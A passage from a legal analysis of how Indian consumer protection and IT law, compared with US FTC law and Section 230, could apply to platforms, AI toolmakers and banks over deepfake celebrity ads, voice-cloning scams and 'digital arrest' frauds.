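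According to a summary by the Press Information Bureau (2023), the government's press office, the guidelines define an endorser as a person or institution that makes an endorsement and whose opinion the advertisement "appears to reflect". The quoted words alone would cover an actor whose face scammers used without his consent, but he did not make the endorsement, so the Authority should have no reason to fine him for it.

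The second set, published on 30 November 2023, concerns dark patterns, which are designs that trick people into choices they did not mean to make. The government told the Rajya Sabha (2024) that it covers 13 practices. Most of them, such as hidden charges and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, have little to do with impersonation. The two closest are disguised advertisements, which could describe a scam made to look like a news interview with a celebrity, and false virus warnings that frighten people into paying for fake repairs. The guidelines would strengthen a case against the advertiser, but they add little to the Act's existing rules on lies, and a voice on the telephone has no screen design for them to regulate.

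### How the Authority has used its powers

The Central Authority appears never to have acted against a deepfake endorsement. The people whose faces scammers steal go to the courts instead. Verma (2026) writes in *Borrowed Clothes* that in almost any week of 2026 a film star, cricketer or television personality was asking the Delhi High Court for help. Those cases protect the celebrity's rights, and the people who lost money are not parties to them. India Briefing's *Deepfake Governance in India* (2026) already advises companies to assess their deepfake exposure under consumer protection law, but that advice precedes any enforcement.

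The Authority's usual cases concern what a seller says about its own product. In February 2026 it fined Raising Superstars, which sells child development programmes, 8 lakh rupees for misleading claims (*BestMediaInfo's CCPA imposes Rs 8 lakh penalty on Raising Superstars*). In 2023 it sent notices to the betting company Lotus 365 and three celebrities who had really endorsed it, including the actor Nawazuddin Siddiqui. Film Information's *Celebs Get Notices for Endorsing 'Misleading Ad'* (2023) reports that the Authority asked the celebrities how they had checked the claim that the company was India's "most trusted sports exchange". They could answer for their endorsements, but a celebrity cloned by a scammer has made no endorsement to explain, and the scammer would ignore the notice.

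The Authority has also pursued platforms, which makes its silence on deepfakes more surprising. According to TaxGuru, a legal and tax news site, it fined Amazon 1 lakh rupees over misleading listings for religious offerings, even though Amazon had removed the listings after receiving the Authority's notice. It also rejected Amazon's claim to immunity as an intermediary, a service that handles other people's electronic records.

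The Authority's case against Meta began in May 2025 with a notice about walkie-talkies on Facebook Marketplace. On 1 January 2026, the Authority fined Meta 10 lakh rupees for misleading advertising and an unfair trade practice, and told it to audit its platform regularly. Meta told the Delhi High Court that Marketplace was only a "notice board" that charged no commission, unlike Amazon, and was therefore outside the Authority's jurisdiction (LexisNexis' *Meta moves Delhi HC against CCPA fine for walkie-talkie sale on Facebook* (2026)).

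The Delhi High Court did not decide that question in *Meta Platforms, Inc. versus Union of India* (2026). Meta withdrew its challenge to the fine and the audit so that it could appeal to the National Commission, where it can also argue that the Act does not apply to it. The judge narrowed an order that barred Meta from ever listing any product without official approval, calling its wording "vague, omnibus and susceptible to abuse". An order telling a platform to stop all deepfake advertisements would probably meet the same objection. An order that named particular advertisements, and perhaps close copies of them, would be more likely to survive.

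### A cloned celebrity sells an investment scheme

Suppose the platform in the example showed its fake celebrity video to Indian users, and the 20 people who lost money to it were all in India.

The advertisement is clearly misleading under both countries' laws. The Act's definition of an endorsement expressly includes depicting a person's likeness, and the scheme falsely claims the celebrity's approval. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to affect consumers' choices, which it could easily do. The scammers are liable under either law, and in India they could also go to prison for the advertisement itself.

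India has no clear equivalent of the means and instrumentalities theory to apply to the toolmaker. The toolmaker did not publish the video, and making software that somebody else uses in an advertisement is a weak basis for calling it a party to the publication. The Authority would have to use its power over hazardous services, which it does not seem to have tried on software of this kind. The FTC's unfairness theory is better developed because of the Qchex case. A developer whose chatbot polished the celebrity's script is even less likely to be liable under the Indian Act, particularly if the scammers used a free version.

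The main difference for the platform is what it must know to be held liable. Under the FTC's 2025 test, complaints and internal fraud scores can count against it. Under section 21, a platform that proves it published the advertisement in the ordinary course of business escapes the fine unless it knew of an official order against the advertisement. User complaints alone would not remove that defence. The walkie-talkie case took eight months to go from notice to order, while a scammer can replace an advertisement in an afternoon. The Authority could answer that a company that selects the most likely victims does more than publish, but the defence also protects anyone who "arranged for the publication", which describes an advertising platform fairly well.

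The 20 victims could take their own claims to a consumer commission, while in the United States an ordinary Section 5 court case would not get them a refund. They would have to overcome the objection that they paid the platform nothing, and perhaps also the objection that investing for profit is a commercial purpose. Their banks are again more promising defendants if the scammers' accounts showed the same sudden activity as the plastics trader's. The Authority's maximum fine of 10 lakh rupees would roughly equal the $10,000 the platform earned from the scammers, and it would not repay the victims.

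## India: when an online service loses its immunity

If a consumer commission decides that a platform's users are its consumers, the platform can still defend itself under section 79 of the Information Technology Act 2000. The section protects an intermediary from liability under any Indian law for information that other people supply, so a platform can raise it against a consumer complaint, a celebrity's lawsuit or a criminal charge. Unlike Section 230 in the US, it protects only services that meet certain conditions. In February 2026 the government added conditions on AI-generated audio, images and video.

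### The conditions

Intermediaries include telecom and network operators, web hosts, search engines, online payment sites and marketplaces, according to the law firm Freshfields. Indian phone companies therefore fall under the same rules as Facebook, whereas the FTC generally cannot sue American carriers.

An intermediary can qualify for immunity by doing no more than providing access to a system that carries or hosts other people's information, or by showing that it did not start the transmission, choose who received it, or select or change its content. Either way, it must also exercise due diligence and follow the government's guidelines. It loses immunity if it conspires in the unlawful act, aids it or induces it, or if it does not quickly remove the material after gaining "actual knowledge" of it or receiving an official notice about it.

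The condition about choosing who receives the information is hard for an advertising platform to meet. The platform in the example picked the retired man because he was likely to respond to the fake celebrity. In *Google v. DRS Logistics* (2023), a dispute over advertisers who bought rivals' trademarks as search keywords, the Delhi High Court held that Google took an active part in the advertising, including selecting who saw it, and could not rely on section 79 if the advertisements infringed. That ruling concerned trademarks, and a platform could still argue that it is a mere host. But it gives an Indian regulator a better starting point than the FTC has in the Ninth Circuit, where matching users with content counts as publishing.

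In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court of India held that an intermediary has "actual knowledge" only when a court has ordered removal or the government has notified the intermediary. The judges thought companies such as Google and Facebook could not be expected to decide which of millions of private requests were justified. So the 25 complaints the toolmaker received, which could make it liable under the FTC's 2025 test, would not amount to actual knowledge in India. Nor would a user's report that the celebrity video is fake.

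In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court ruled less favourably for platforms, dismissing a challenge by the social network X to Sahyog, a government portal through which officials send removal notices. The judge reasoned that *Shreya Singhal* concerned an older set of rules and did not apply to the current ones, which date from 2021. X appealed.

### What marketplaces must do

Rule 5 of the Consumer Protection (E-Commerce) Rules 2020 requires a marketplace that wants section 79 immunity to meet that section's conditions and follow the intermediary guidelines. The rule still cites the 2011 guidelines, which the 2021 rules replaced, but a court would presumably read it as referring to the 2021 rules.

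The same rule requires a marketplace to obtain an undertaking from its sellers that their descriptions and pictures are accurate, and to show buyers each seller's name, address and customer-care number. If Facebook had owed and met the duty to show those details for the shop that sold Tribhuvan Bhongade his shoes, he would not have needed to search for a helpline and find a scammer's number instead. Meta's argument that Facebook Marketplace is only a notice board matters partly because a service that is not a marketplace also escapes these duties.

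Another provision applies the Consumer Protection Act to any violation of the E-Commerce Rules. A marketplace that neglects its due diligence therefore risks losing its immunity and, arguably, also breaks a consumer rule. The duties specific to marketplaces do not apply to the toolmaker, because it sells its own subscriptions and hosts no other sellers.

### The 2026 rules on synthetic content

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) announced amendments to the intermediary rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. The *Summary Note* (2026) by the Indian law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas called the timetable aggressive. The amendments followed a draft released in October 2025, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co.

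India's amended IT rules regulate "synthetically generated information". According to *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* on Vikaspedia, a government portal, the term covers audio, images and video created or altered by computer to appear authentic and to depict a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from the real thing. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of answers to common questions that has no legal force, gives voice cloning as an example and excludes subtitles, translations and routine edits such as cropping and noise reduction.

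The cloned grandson and the celebrity video plainly meet the definition. The script for the fake bank officer does not, because it is text, so a developer whose chatbot wrote it has no duty to label it, however convincing it is.

The duties fall on intermediaries that offer tools for creating or spreading such content, according to DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026), a notice from an Indian data security industry body. The toolmaker is probably an intermediary, since it receives and processes a subscriber's recording on the subscriber's behalf. A developer that posts a model for download doesn't handle anyone's records afterward, so it is probably not an intermediary for what people make with the model and has neither the duties nor the immunity.

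A covered toolmaker has two main duties. First, it must take reasonable technical measures to stop its product from making prohibited content. Nishith Desai Associates summarise this as a ban on generating such content with the intermediary's own computer resources. MeitY's list of prohibited content includes sexual images made without consent, forged documents and deceptive impersonation, such as a deepfake of someone saying what they never said. Second, the toolmaker must label the content it does allow and embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. For audio, the label is a spoken disclosure at the start. MeitY adds that the product may not offer an option to remove a watermark or export a file without its metadata.

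The label would do little for the grandmother, because a scammer can cut off the spoken disclosure before playing the clip, and the metadata stays in the file when he plays the sound down a phone line. The duty to prevent deceptive impersonation would help her much more. It comes close to requiring the consent check that the FTC would have to justify by weighing costs and benefits, although the word "reasonable" leaves room to argue about whether a ticked box is enough.

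Social media services with at least five million registered users in India must also ask users, before they post, whether the content is synthetic. The service must use technical measures to check the answer and label the content if it is synthetic. Scammers will answer no, so the rule works against them only if the checks do. The government has introduced two detection tools, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, according to *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (IANS, 2026), a news agency report on an official statement that August.

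An intermediary now has three hours, down from 36, to act on a court order or an official's reasoned notice, and two hours, down from 24, to act on a complaint about nudity, morphed images or impersonation. The two-hour deadline partly makes up for *Shreya Singhal*, because the person impersonated can trigger it without going to court. Under the 2021 rules, only that person or someone acting for them can use this route. The celebrity can therefore use it against the video, but a man who lost money to the video has to use the ordinary grievance process, which allows 36 hours for some removal requests and seven days for the rest.

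### What a breach costs

An intermediary that breaks the 2021 rules loses its section 79 immunity. MeitY explains that a large platform which knowingly permits or promotes synthetic content in breach of the rules, or fails to act on it, is deemed to have failed due diligence. Read literally, rule 7 could strip a platform of protection for everything it hosts because of one unlabelled video. A court would more likely limit the loss to the content in dispute.

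A firm that loses the immunity loses a defence, but the victim must still name a law that the firm broke. For the platform, this could be the Consumer Protection Act's provisions on misleading advertisements. The toolmaker may not have broken any law, since the grandmother is not its consumer and the software made no false statement of its own. The immunity may be of little use to the toolmaker anyway, because the claim most likely to succeed against it concerns its own lack of safeguards, not what its subscribers said.

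The Information Technology Act, as amended in 2023, has a residual penalty of up to 100,000 rupees for breaking a rule that has no penalty of its own, plus compensation of up to 1 million rupees from a company to a person affected. That ceiling would cover the grandmother's $9,000, and the provision does not require her to have bought anything. An intermediary would argue that due diligence is a condition of immunity, not a separate duty, so failing to meet it only exposes the intermediary to other laws.

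The new rules could also help victims find the scammers. An intermediary must act against users who make unlawful synthetic content, for example by suspending their accounts, and must preserve the evidence. According to Vikaspedia, it must also identify the user to the complainant or the authorities where the law requires it.

Identifying the scammer matters because prosecution is straightforward once the police have a name. Section 66D of the Act punishes cheating by personation through a computer or communication device with up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees. It applies whether or not the scammer sold anything, so it covers someone who poses as a victim's grandson as well as someone who poses as a bank officer. The Act also punishes abetment, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the toolmaker intended to help, and its failure to open complaints would not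 prove that intent.

### Challenges to the removal rules

The February amendments also changed rule 4(4), which had asked large platforms to "endeavour" to use automated tools. They must now use such tools to find and block content "exactly identical" to material they have already removed under an order or official notice. Sinha (2026), in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the increase to automated detection of identical copies.

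The Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, disputes this. On 25 November its social media head asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the mandate, alleging that Meta had blocked birthday greetings and wedding invitations because they carried the name or photograph of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. Jha reports in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name* that the social media head accuses Meta in the petition of using Gandhi's name and photograph as keywords. Meta opposed the petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case to 18 January. The news site LiveLaw has brought its own challenge after Instagram removed its videos about Supreme Court hearings.

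The Sahyog portal is under challenge too. The Bombay High Court adjourned petitions by the comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani without setting a new date (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*). X asked the Gujarat High Court to change an order requiring X to join the portal (LiveLaw, 2026, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*).

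These cases concern removal, so the labelling and prevention duties could survive even if the challengers win. But the dispute over rule 4(4) shows a weakness in using the rule against scams. If Meta's tools catch only exact copies, a scammer can evade them by trimming a second from the celebrity video. If the tools catch more than that, as the petitioners allege, they also catch political speech.

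### Injunctions for celebrities

A court order against named links gives platforms actual knowledge of those links, so a platform that ignores the order risks losing its immunity. This is one reason film stars and singers go to the High Courts. Only some of the orders cover the firms that made the fakes possible.

In September 2023 the actor Anil Kapoor sued sixteen named defendants and unknown others in the Delhi High Court. Some were selling goods or courses with his picture, and others had spread altered images of him. Justice Prathiba Singh, without hearing the defendants, barred them from exploiting his name, likeness or voice, including through AI and deepfakes. She told domain registrars to lock web addresses that used his name, and directed the government to have specified links blocked. The order was aimed at people who used AI to imitate Kapoor but placed no duty on the suppliers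 of the software.

The Bombay High Court went further in the singer Arijit Singh's case. In July 2024 Justice R. I. Chagla granted an interim order against defendants including businesses that offered AI tools for turning any recording into an imitation of Singh's voice. He reasoned that supplying such a tool without a celebrity's permission itself violates that person's personality rights. The court followed that reasoning in September 2025 in the singer Asha Bhosle's suit against Mayk, an American AI company.

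The Bombay reasoning makes a toolmaker liable for supplying the tool, without proof of a fraud or of any knowledge of one, so it is broader than anything the FTC has claimed. Its authority is limited, because both orders were made early in the proceedings and Singh's came before the defendants had been heard. The tools in those cases offered a particular singer's voice, whereas the toolmaker in the example clones whatever voice a subscriber uploads and could argue that it offers nobody's voice until then. The grandson isn't a celebrity, so he would have to rely on a general right to privacy. An order in his favour would stop the cloning of his voice but would not return his grandmother's money.

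### The "digital arrest" case

In a "digital arrest" scam, callers pose as police or judges, accuse victims of a crime, and keep them on a call until they pay. Indian law has no procedure called digital arrest. The government counted 21,928 complaints involving more than 6.47 billion rupees in the first eight months of 2026, according to Sunny in *Supreme Court Wants a WhatsApp Plan for Digital Arrest Scams*. The average was about 295,000 rupees (roughly $3,200) per complaint.

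The Supreme Court took up the problem on its own initiative after an elderly couple wrote to it in 2025. Roy reports in *Supreme Court to vet RBI’s digital fraud regulations before notification* that they had lost 10.5 million rupees to impostors with forged court orders. The case doesn't depend on AI, since a uniform and a forged document are enough for the scam, but it shows who the judges think should bear the losses.

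The Supreme Court has placed its heaviest demands on banks. On 4 August 2026 it gave the Reserve Bank of India four weeks to circulate a procedure for "mule" accounts, which criminals use to receive and move stolen money (The Pioneer's *SC issues nationwide directions to tackle digital fraud* (2026)). On 29 October the court said that the Reserve Bank's forthcoming regulations must make a bank repay at least the full loss when its lack of due diligence allowed the fraud. The judges also want banks to suspend transfers that don't fit an account's history, tell the police and check in person. Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked why banks should not face strict liability. The Reserve Bank proposed to issue the regulations by 30 November and bring them into force by the end of the year, but the court wanted to examine them first.

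The court gave platforms a much lighter instruction. WhatsApp and other intermediaries must tell the court and the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre what measures they choose to propose. WhatsApp's lawyer said it had acted against 9,400 accounts and was developing software to warn users about suspicious ones, according to The Pioneer's *SC asks WhatsApp, others to list measures to prevent digital arrest*.

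The court's earlier directions concerning carriers dealt with the misuse of SIM cards and SIM boxes, which hold many cards and can make foreign calls look local. In August it told a government committee to examine telecom safeguards, according to Mehta's *Digital Arrest Scams*. The committee is also considering a scheme under which several kinds of firm would share liability and compensate victims.

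This would help the 180 victims in the example who dealt with a fake bank officer, and perhaps the grandmother too, because a sudden $9,000 transfer from a pensioner's account is the kind of payment the judges want banks to stop. It would not affect the toolmaker, but a statute might. In July the government's lawyer told the court that a law dealing with deepfakes and digital arrests was coming, according to Roy's *Supreme Court calls for separate offence on digital arrests*.

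### A missing label as proof of an unfair trade practice

No Indian decision appears to have treated a breach of the synthetic content rules as an unfair trade practice. The nearest authority is the Nagpur commission's order against ICICI Bank, in which the commission found the service deficient partly because the bank could not show that it had followed the Reserve Bank's monitoring rules. But Prachi Dhoke was the bank's customer, and the comparable person here would be a toolmaker's subscriber who received unlabelled audio. A commission could apply the same reasoning to that case, though such a subscriber would seldom have lost anything.

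The 300 victims would have to rely on the wider category of unfair trade practices, where the argument is only a suggestion. A consumer association or the Central Authority could argue that selling unlabelled clones is a deceptive method. India Briefing's advice to companies about deepfakes gives this argument some support but has no legal weight. The firm would answer that the intermediary rules carry their own sanction and, unlike the E-Commerce Rules, do not apply the Consumer Protection Act to breaches. The Act also attributes a false statement only to the person who caused it.

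Causation is also a problem. A label on the celebrity video might have warned the 20 people who invested, so its absence is useful evidence against the platform, but a label on the grandson's voice would never have reached the grandmother. The regulator would do better to rely on the duty to prevent deceptive impersonation, or to find a toolmaker that lied about its compliance in its advertising.

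### Section 79 and Section 230 compared

| Question | Section 230 | Section 79 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a service take precautions to qualify? | No | Yes, due diligence under government rules |
| Does a victim's complaint end the protection? | No | Not as "actual knowledge", though ignoring a complaint the rules cover can |
| Does an official removal notice matter? | Usually not | Yes, the service has three hours |
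| Does choosing the audience matter? | Not in the Ninth Circuit, perhaps in the Third | Arguably yes |
| Does it cover text that the platform's own AI wrote? | Doubtful | Doubtful, since it protects only third-party information |

India's government can add a safeguard by changing the conditions for immunity, as it did in February, about four months after publishing a draft. The FTC would probably need years to write a comparable rule, and Section 230 might still block it. But Indian officials can also use the conditions against speech they dislike, and a platform with three hours to decide has a strong incentive to remove content without examining it closely. American platforms face much less of that pressure, but Section 230 may defeat an American scam victim's lawsuit before a court examines what the platform did. An Indian victim is more likely to get past the immunity and then find that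 the Consumer Protection Act gives her no claim.
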